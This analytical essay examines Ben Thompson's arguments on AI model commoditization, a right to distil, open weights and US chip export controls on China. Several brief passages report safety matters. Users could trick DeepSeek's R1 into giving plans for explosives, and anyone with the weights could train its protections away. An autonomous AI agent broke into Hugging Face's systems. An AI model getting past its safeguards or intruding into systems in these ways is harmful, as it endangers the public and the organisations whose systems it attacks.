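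Even the remaining price difference may disappear in practice, because K3 reportedly uses many more tokens than Sol to reach an answer. If it uses twice as many, the output costs the same. Thompson concluded that tokens are not a commodity because those from different models are not interchangeable, although correct answers are. In that sense, he thought intelligence was becoming a commodity for many useful tasks, such as building a simple app, though most buyers still insisted on the best models.

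### The cheapest supplier

Thompson used an example to explain who makes money in a commodity market. In it, three suppliers can each make ten units, at different costs, and customers want 25 units at a price of $20.

| Supplier | Cost per unit | Units sold | Profit per unit | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | 10 | $10 | $100 |
| B | $15 | 10 | $5 | $50 |
| C | $20 | 5 | $0 | $0 |

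A and B together can make only 20 units, so customers need C, which won't sell for less than $20. Everyone can therefore charge $20. C bears the shortfall in demand because A and B can slightly undercut it. C also has nothing left to pay for research or debt, so it eventually goes bankrupt.

The example also suggests what might happen when chips become less scarce. Suppose A doubles its capacity to 20 units. If demand stays at 25, customers no longer need C, and the price falls to about $15. A now sells 20 units at a profit of $5 each and still makes $100, while B makes no profit. A fall in prices can therefore leave the other suppliers with no profit while the lowest-cost supplier earns as much as before.

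Thompson now thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were probably supplier A. They reach each level of ability months before anyone else, and use that time, with help from their own best models, to make models at that level cheaper to run. They also have more customers to spread across their chips, and their models need fewer tokens for each answer.

Thompson used the same theory in the FAQ, where he also wrote that the producer with the lowest costs wins a commodity market. In January 2025 he thought that producer was DeepSeek. He later changed his mind about who had the lowest costs, and this is the least supported part of the new article. He "highly" doubted that Chinese models were cheaper to serve, but gave no figures for what any lab spends on an answer. Open weights also let many companies compete to run the same model efficiently, so it may be possible to serve K3 for less than Moonshot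 charges.

The example also leaves out training. If A had spent $120 to develop its product, it would lose money despite being the cheapest supplier. Thompson expected the inference market to grow much faster than training costs, so the leading labs could lower prices and make up the difference by selling more. He also argued that models might never become perfect commodities, because labs learn from the requests they serve and programmers tend to stay with the first coding tool they adopt, whether Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

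### A right to distil

If the leading labs are safe anyway, they need less protection from copying. Thompson proposed a law that would declare collecting training data fair use, which would free the labs from copyright claims. In exchange, the law would forbid terms of service that ban distillation, at least for American customers. Willison liked that this addressed the hypocrisy of labs that train on unlicensed data and then forbid others to train on their output.

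Thompson worried most about American open models, which he thought were worse than Chinese ones because their makers obey the big labs' terms of service and Chinese labs often don't. Thinking Machines, an American startup, had just released an open-weights model that relied on Chinese models to get its reinforcement learning started. In Thompson's view, American companies were indirectly distilling the big labs' models, "just with a detour through Chinese labs". Since he thought it nearly impossible to stop the Chinese labs, he wanted American companies to have the same access to the big labs' models.

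The labs' objection is partly about money. Anthropic argues that distillation gives a competitor powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them. Thompson took this problem seriously in the FAQ. His new answer works only if, as he believes, low serving costs can sustain the leading labs. If he is wrong, the law he proposes would weaken the companies whose models others want to copy.

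Anthropic also objects on safety grounds. It trains Claude to refuse requests for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and says that a model distilled from Claude is unlikely to retain those refusals. It also fears that foreign militaries and surveillance agencies will use distilled models. Thompson's proposal could be limited to American companies, but even then it would make enforcement harder. A lab that sees many repetitive requests can now block them all for breaching its terms. Under his proposed law, it would first have to work out which requests came from American companies.

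### The case for open weights

The FAQ opens its case for openness with Liang Wenfeng, who said that DeepSeek loses nothing by publishing research and that doing so helps it attract talented people, because engineers enjoy seeing others build on their work. He promised that DeepSeek would not become closed, but his reason, that having a strong technical ecosystem "first" was more important, leaves open the possibility that it will do so once that ecosystem exists.

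Thompson contrasted this with OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in 2019, which he considered arrogant and futile. But in the statement he quoted, OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce its work and said it wanted to give people more time to discuss the consequences. So R1's existence six years later doesn't show that the delay was useless.

Thompson's attack on Biden's executive order has a similar weakness. He was right that rules can protect established companies, and that AI companies had lobbied for some. But the order's reporting requirement for large models applied only to training runs above 10²⁶ operations, at least twenty times what V3's training used, so an American company could have trained V3 without triggering it. Trump had also revoked the order a week before the FAQ appeared.

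Thompson argues that many AIs are safer than a few under one board. This is a good answer to the fear that one company will gain too much power, but a poor one to the fear of misuse, because if a thousand groups can run a dangerous model, safety depends on the least careful of them. It also doesn't help if the danger is losing control of AI systems in general, since adding more systems doesn't make any of them easier to control.

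DeepSeek acknowledged part of the problem in the revised R1 paper, where it rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's. It warned that users could trick R1 into producing plans for making explosives, that better reasoning made such plans more workable, and that anyone with the weights could train the protections away. DeepSeek runs an additional filter that makes R1 safer, but people who download the model don't have to use one. Once a company has published a model's weights, it also can't withdraw the model if it proves dangerous, as it could with a closed one.

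Thompson's best evidence on the other side came in July 2026, after an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Its security team tried to investigate using leading American models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the models could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The team instead ran GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 log entries. Thompson blamed Trump administration directives for keeping defenders from using the best American models for such work, and called the result "insane".

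The incident shows that defenders need capable models, and Hugging Face advised others to have one ready on their own machines so that sensitive data stays in-house. That doesn't mean every capable model should be open, because labs could loosen restrictions for verified security teams. Loosening restrictions was the first thing Thompson asked for.

### Open models after the FAQ

American policy moved somewhat closer to Thompson's position. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged companies to release open models, and the next month OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weights language models since GPT-2. A year later, Thompson still thought American open models were worse than Chinese ones.

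Chinese companies have been less consistent than Liang's promise might suggest. Alibaba stopped publishing the weights of its best models early in 2026. In July, days after K3 came out, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 Max and said the weights would follow soon. Thompson suspected that the company had changed course because Xi Jinping had given a speech the week before calling for open source and linking AI to the "physical world" of industry.

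Thompson saw China's support for open models as a strategy called commoditizing your complements. A company that sells printers benefits from cheap paper, and a country that leads in robots and manufacturing benefits from cheap AI. Free models also take business from American labs. Xi spoke of sharing and cooperation in his speech, so the competitive motive is Thompson's interpretation. But it would explain why China might keep supporting open models even if its AI companies would earn more by closing them.

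## Did chip controls hold China back or spur it on?

Thompson claimed in his Stratechery article that the chip controls had led directly to DeepSeek's efficiency gains, that those gains would carry over to Huawei's Ascend chips, and that denying China technology may work briefly but creates rivals in the long run. The first claim could be true even if the controls were a good idea, because a company can respond cleverly to a handicap and still be worse off for having it.

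### DeepSeek's efficiency

Amodei credited DeepSeek's success to its talented engineers and did not think the controls were the main reason it innovated. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Hopper chips, which he guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the major American labs owned.

Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS paper on DeepSeek, added that every leading lab pursues efficiency because it saves money. High-Flyer was obsessed with efficient computing before the controls, since high-speed traders profit from being slightly faster. Allen accepted that the controls influenced which kinds of efficiency DeepSeek worked on. That fits V3's design, in which some techniques made up for the H800's slow links and others would have helped on any chip. ICLE, an American law and economics centre, repeated the stronger claim in a policy brief, but its example was Thompson's detail about the 20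 processing units, so the brief adds no new evidence.

DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang, said in July 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". When R1 became popular, DeepSeek had outages and stopped accepting new users. It blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thought it had more likely run out of computing capacity.

Liang's complaint doesn't fit easily with Amodei's argument. If DeepSeek had nearly as many chips as its American rivals, the controls can't have forced it to innovate, but they can't have held it back much either. Amodei answered that most of the effect was still to come, and he expected the gap to grow greatly with the next generation of data centres.

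CSIS blamed the delay on the first version of the rules. Officials knew in October 2022 that Nvidia might design a chip for China with slower links, but expected this to take years. They didn't realize that Nvidia builds fuses into its chips so it can switch off defective parts. Nvidia blew fuses on A100s to slow their links and sold them as A800s, which calculated just as fast. Officials understood the problem by December 2022 but took until October 2023 to fix it. In the year to that October, Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion, though not all of that came from AI chips. V3 is therefore weak evidence of what a Chinese lab can do under strict controls.

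### Huawei's chips

The second claim is partly true, because a model that needs less arithmetic per token costs less to run on any chip. But DeepSeek published its methods, so American labs can use them too. CSIS argued that American companies might gain more from them because they have more chips.

Thompson made a fuller case for Huawei a month after the FAQ, in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*. He expected SMIC to stay at roughly 7 nanometres unless a Chinese company developed extreme ultraviolet machines. But inference is often limited mainly by how fast a chip can read its memory, which designers can improve without finer circuits. China could also make up for less efficient chips by building more data centres and supplying more power. Its technology companies had the motivation and the programmers to make Huawei's chips usable.

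Thompson thought those chips could become a serious alternative to Nvidia's, particularly for inference. Training a leading model is harder, because thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly.

Huawei's bigger problem is quantity. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* explained that total computing power is what matters, and that it depends on both the quality of the chips and their number. For example, if each Nvidia chip did three times the work of a Huawei chip and Nvidia made five times as many, Nvidia's output would provide fifteen times as much computing power.

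CSIS wrote in March 2025 that Huawei and SMIC were having trouble producing AI chips, and it expected the quality gap with Nvidia to widen. It thought that without extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC would probably stay at 7 nanometres, or a flawed 5-nanometre process, for many years while Nvidia moved to 2 nanometres and beyond. The chief executive of ASML, the only company that makes those machines, said banning their export would put China 10 to 15 years behind the West.

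Huawei has also had foreign help. In 2020 the United States barred it from using TSMC, yet government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) for Huawei's Ascend 910B. SMIC makes Ascend chips too, but almost entirely with Western equipment. Huawei's progress is therefore poor evidence that a country cut off from foreign technology will quickly build its own.

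### How long does a lead need to last?

Amodei supports the controls because he thinks a short-term lead in AI would matter a great deal. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars to make. He expected several American companies to have that many chips. If China also got them, both countries would have powerful AI, and he feared that China would devote more of its talent and money to military uses and eventually pull ahead. Otherwise, the United States and its allies would have such AI to themselves for a while, and that temporary lead might become a lasting one because AI can help build better AI.

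Amodei said he wanted to stop authoritarian governments from gaining military dominance, and that everyone should share the benefits in science and medicine. He doubted that smuggling could supply China with enough chips, arguing that people can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide even $10 billion.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. The strong chip industry China will have in the late 2030s matters a lot if AI improves gradually for decades, but hardly at all if decisive AI arrives within a few years. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, calls this the fundamental question in the debate. In its assessment, AI models could not yet build their successors without human help, but might be able to soon.

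They also estimated how much more computing capacity the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese companies could use. They compared two policies: renting American chips to China through the big American cloud companies, and strictly enforcing the controls and cancelling H200 sales.

| American policy | US advantage in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | US advantage in 2030 if it grows quickly |
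|---|---|---|
| Rent chips to China | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

If Thompson is right that strict controls make China's chip industry grow quickly and that access to American chips would slow it down, the United States would have a fivefold advantage in 2030 under either strict controls or renting. But its advantage in 2027 would be larger under strict controls, at about twelvefold compared with sevenfold under renting. This supports Amodei's position if the next few years are decisive. The outlook after 2030 supports Thompson's, because China's chip industry would by then be stronger under strict controls than under renting.

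Many of the people arguing about this have something at stake. Amodei's company competes with Chinese labs. Jensen Huang, who has argued against the controls for years, is chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips. SemiAnalysis sells data on chip shipments. Allen used to work on AI at the Department of Defense. Thompson had lived in Taipei on and off for more than two decades, and his proposal was largely about Taiwan.

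### Thompson's plan

In "AI Promise and Chip Precariousness", published on 25 February 2025, Thompson argued that China had a strong reason to leave Taiwan alone as long as it needed TSMC, because an invasion would destroy TSMC's factories. The controls had weakened that reason by pushing Chinese companies towards SMIC. Meanwhile, the American AI industry had become completely dependent on Taiwan.

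His solution was to make China dependent again. The United States would let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and let Huawei have its own chips made at TSMC. It would also close the loopholes in the equipment controls, so that SMIC and other Chinese manufacturers fell further behind. At home, it would subsidize factories for older chips, a market Taiwan also dominates. It would also find customers for Intel's struggling manufacturing business, for instance by subsidizing Nvidia chips made by Intel.

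Thompson admitted he found parts of this plan distasteful or "downright dangerous". Selling China the best chips would "without question" unleash its AI industry. Tighter equipment controls might push China to develop its own machines, and would cost Western manufacturers money they could have spent on research.

But Thompson also thought the chip controls would be dangerous if they succeeded. China has been able to wait to attack Taiwan because its position relative to the United States improves every year. If it expected the United States to gain military AI that it couldn't match, it would have a reason to attack sooner. This is a good objection to Amodei, whose hope of a lasting American lead depends on China not taking drastic action to prevent it.

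The plan partly contradicts the FAQ, in which Thompson criticized competing with China by denying it technology. He now wanted to withhold more equipment from China, and he accepted the risk of creating new rivals for Taiwan's sake.

The plan also needs China's cooperation. According to CSIS, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, had told Xi Jinping a week earlier that he was leading more than 2,000 companies in an effort to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. Thompson expected Huawei to use TSMC anyway if it could, because TSMC would make it better chips. Huawei's engineers may prefer that, but the Chinese government also influences the decision.

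### Policy since the FAQ

- April 2025: The Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 to China.
- May 2025: It withdrew the AI Diffusion Framework, Biden's plan for licensing chip sales to most of the world.
- July 2025: It reversed the H20 ban. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* described this as an attempt to return to the time before October 2022.
- December 2025: Trump allowed Nvidia to sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government, according to ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*. The Commerce Department considers licences case by case, according to CSIS's *Export Controls*.
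- June 2026: The administration held off blacklisting DeepSeek.
- November 2026: The Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres. The rule also requires licences for data centres in Malaysia and four other countries, as Parekh (2026) explained in *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen*.
- December 2026: Several bills were pending. The House had already passed one of them, the Remote Access Security Act, according to SemiAnalysis's *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (2026). Congress was also considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill.

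Thompson supported the H200 sales. In an update summarized on Stratechery's *Trade* page, he wrote that they effectively unwound Biden's controls and returned the US to its longstanding policy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz opposed them in *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular*. He considered computing power America's greatest advantage in AI, and the H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the effect would depend on how many chips were sold. Millions of H200s might upend the AI race, but a limited supply, with each shipment used as leverage, would matter much less.

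The sales were only part of what Thompson had asked for. The United States did not let Huawei use TSMC again, and the November 2026 rule made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, argued in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that the controls were pushing Chinese companies towards local suppliers and so building the rival that Washington fears. But he also pointed out that Beijing itself has discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips. Beijing would therefore probably want a domestic chip industry with or without the controls, and lifting them might do little to keep China dependent on American chips.

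Some Chinese commentators did worry about dependence. One, quoted in ChinaTalk's *H200s Sale*, thought renewed Nvidia sales would hurt Chinese chipmakers in the long run because reliance on Nvidia's ecosystem might become irreversible. This is the dependence Thompson wants chip sales to produce, so the worry suggests his plan could work if Beijing let companies buy freely.

### Jensen Huang

A scandal at Nvidia strengthened supporters of the controls. In October 2026 the New York Times reported that Huang had a close relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that the American government was investigating over its supply of computing power to Chinese customers. The newspaper wrote that American officials had concluded she was a Chinese spy, but the FBI and the Justice Department said they had not reached that conclusion, as Wu and Kuo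 (2026) noted in *Oh, Jensen!*

Huang resigned on 12 November and returned eleven days later under pressure from Trump, according to Needham's *The extremely sordid resurrection of Jensen Huang* (2026). While he was away, the Commerce Department issued its rule on overseas data centres. Rhodium Group cited reports that the department had earlier paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted it. The department put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist on 23 November. Mueller complained that coverage of the scandal assumed the controls were wise.

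Thompson had hoped Huang would survive, and blamed his fall on the long fight over the controls. In *Obituaries*, Thompson (2026) wrote that Nvidia had obeyed "the letter of the law, never the spirit". He stressed that Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia chips abroad, whereas moving restricted chips into China was illegal. He treated claims that Megaspeed had supplied the Chinese military as rumour. Two days later, in *Nvidia Earnings; Office Convergence; OS Wars, AI Edition*, Thompson (2026) judged that Huang probably wasn't coming back, but Huang returned within a week.

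### How far behind is China?

Chinese models have not been far behind. In January 2025, Amodei judged that V3 came close to American models that were seven to ten months older, though he thought Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained much better at real-world coding. In March 2025, CSIS judged DeepSeek's models broadly comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024. By July 2026, Moonshot's K3 had come close to the best American models. These are rough judgements, and they compare Chinese models only with ones that American labs had released. Amodei expected the gap in chips to grow greatly. There is little sign that the gap in models has done so, though these comparisons don't prove that it has narrowed.

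A rough calculation suggests that the gap should be larger. If the cost of training a model of a given quality falls fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, a lab with a seventh of its rival's computing power would take about 17 months to match the rival's current model. National totals are a poor guide to how much computing power any one lab can use for training, and American companies use many of their chips to serve customers. Still, something seems to be helping Chinese labs, perhaps distillation, good engineering, or more chips than the controls are supposed to allow.

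SemiAnalysis thinks they have many more. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimated that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is between 750,000 and a million chips.

Nanos and colleagues draw part of their evidence from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending there, mainly because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it first ships them. The difference therefore reveals servers that travel through other countries. Many of these are ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. But the servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, so the researchers concluded that many of them were AI servers.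 They put the value at $11 billion or more in 2026. That is already more than the $10 billion Amodei thought would be hard to hide, although the trade does show up in public data.

Those figures exclude chips Chinese companies rent abroad. Giant data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Parekh summarized. Until November 2026, Chinese labs could legally rent chips they weren't allowed to buy.

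This makes it hard to test either side's view. China has never had to manage under strict controls. It could buy H800s until late 2023, large-scale smuggling had begun by early 2024, and it later had access to rented chips and licensed H20s and H200s. When a Chinese lab does well, supporters of the controls can point to the chips that got through, and critics can say that scarcity made its engineers inventive. Leaky controls may even combine the disadvantages of strict controls and no controls, since they give Beijing a reason to build its own chip industry while Chinese labs continue to train on Nvidia's chips.

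The November 2026 rule could be a better test if the United States enforces it. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks have paused some loans for data centres there. But Nanos and colleagues pointed out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.
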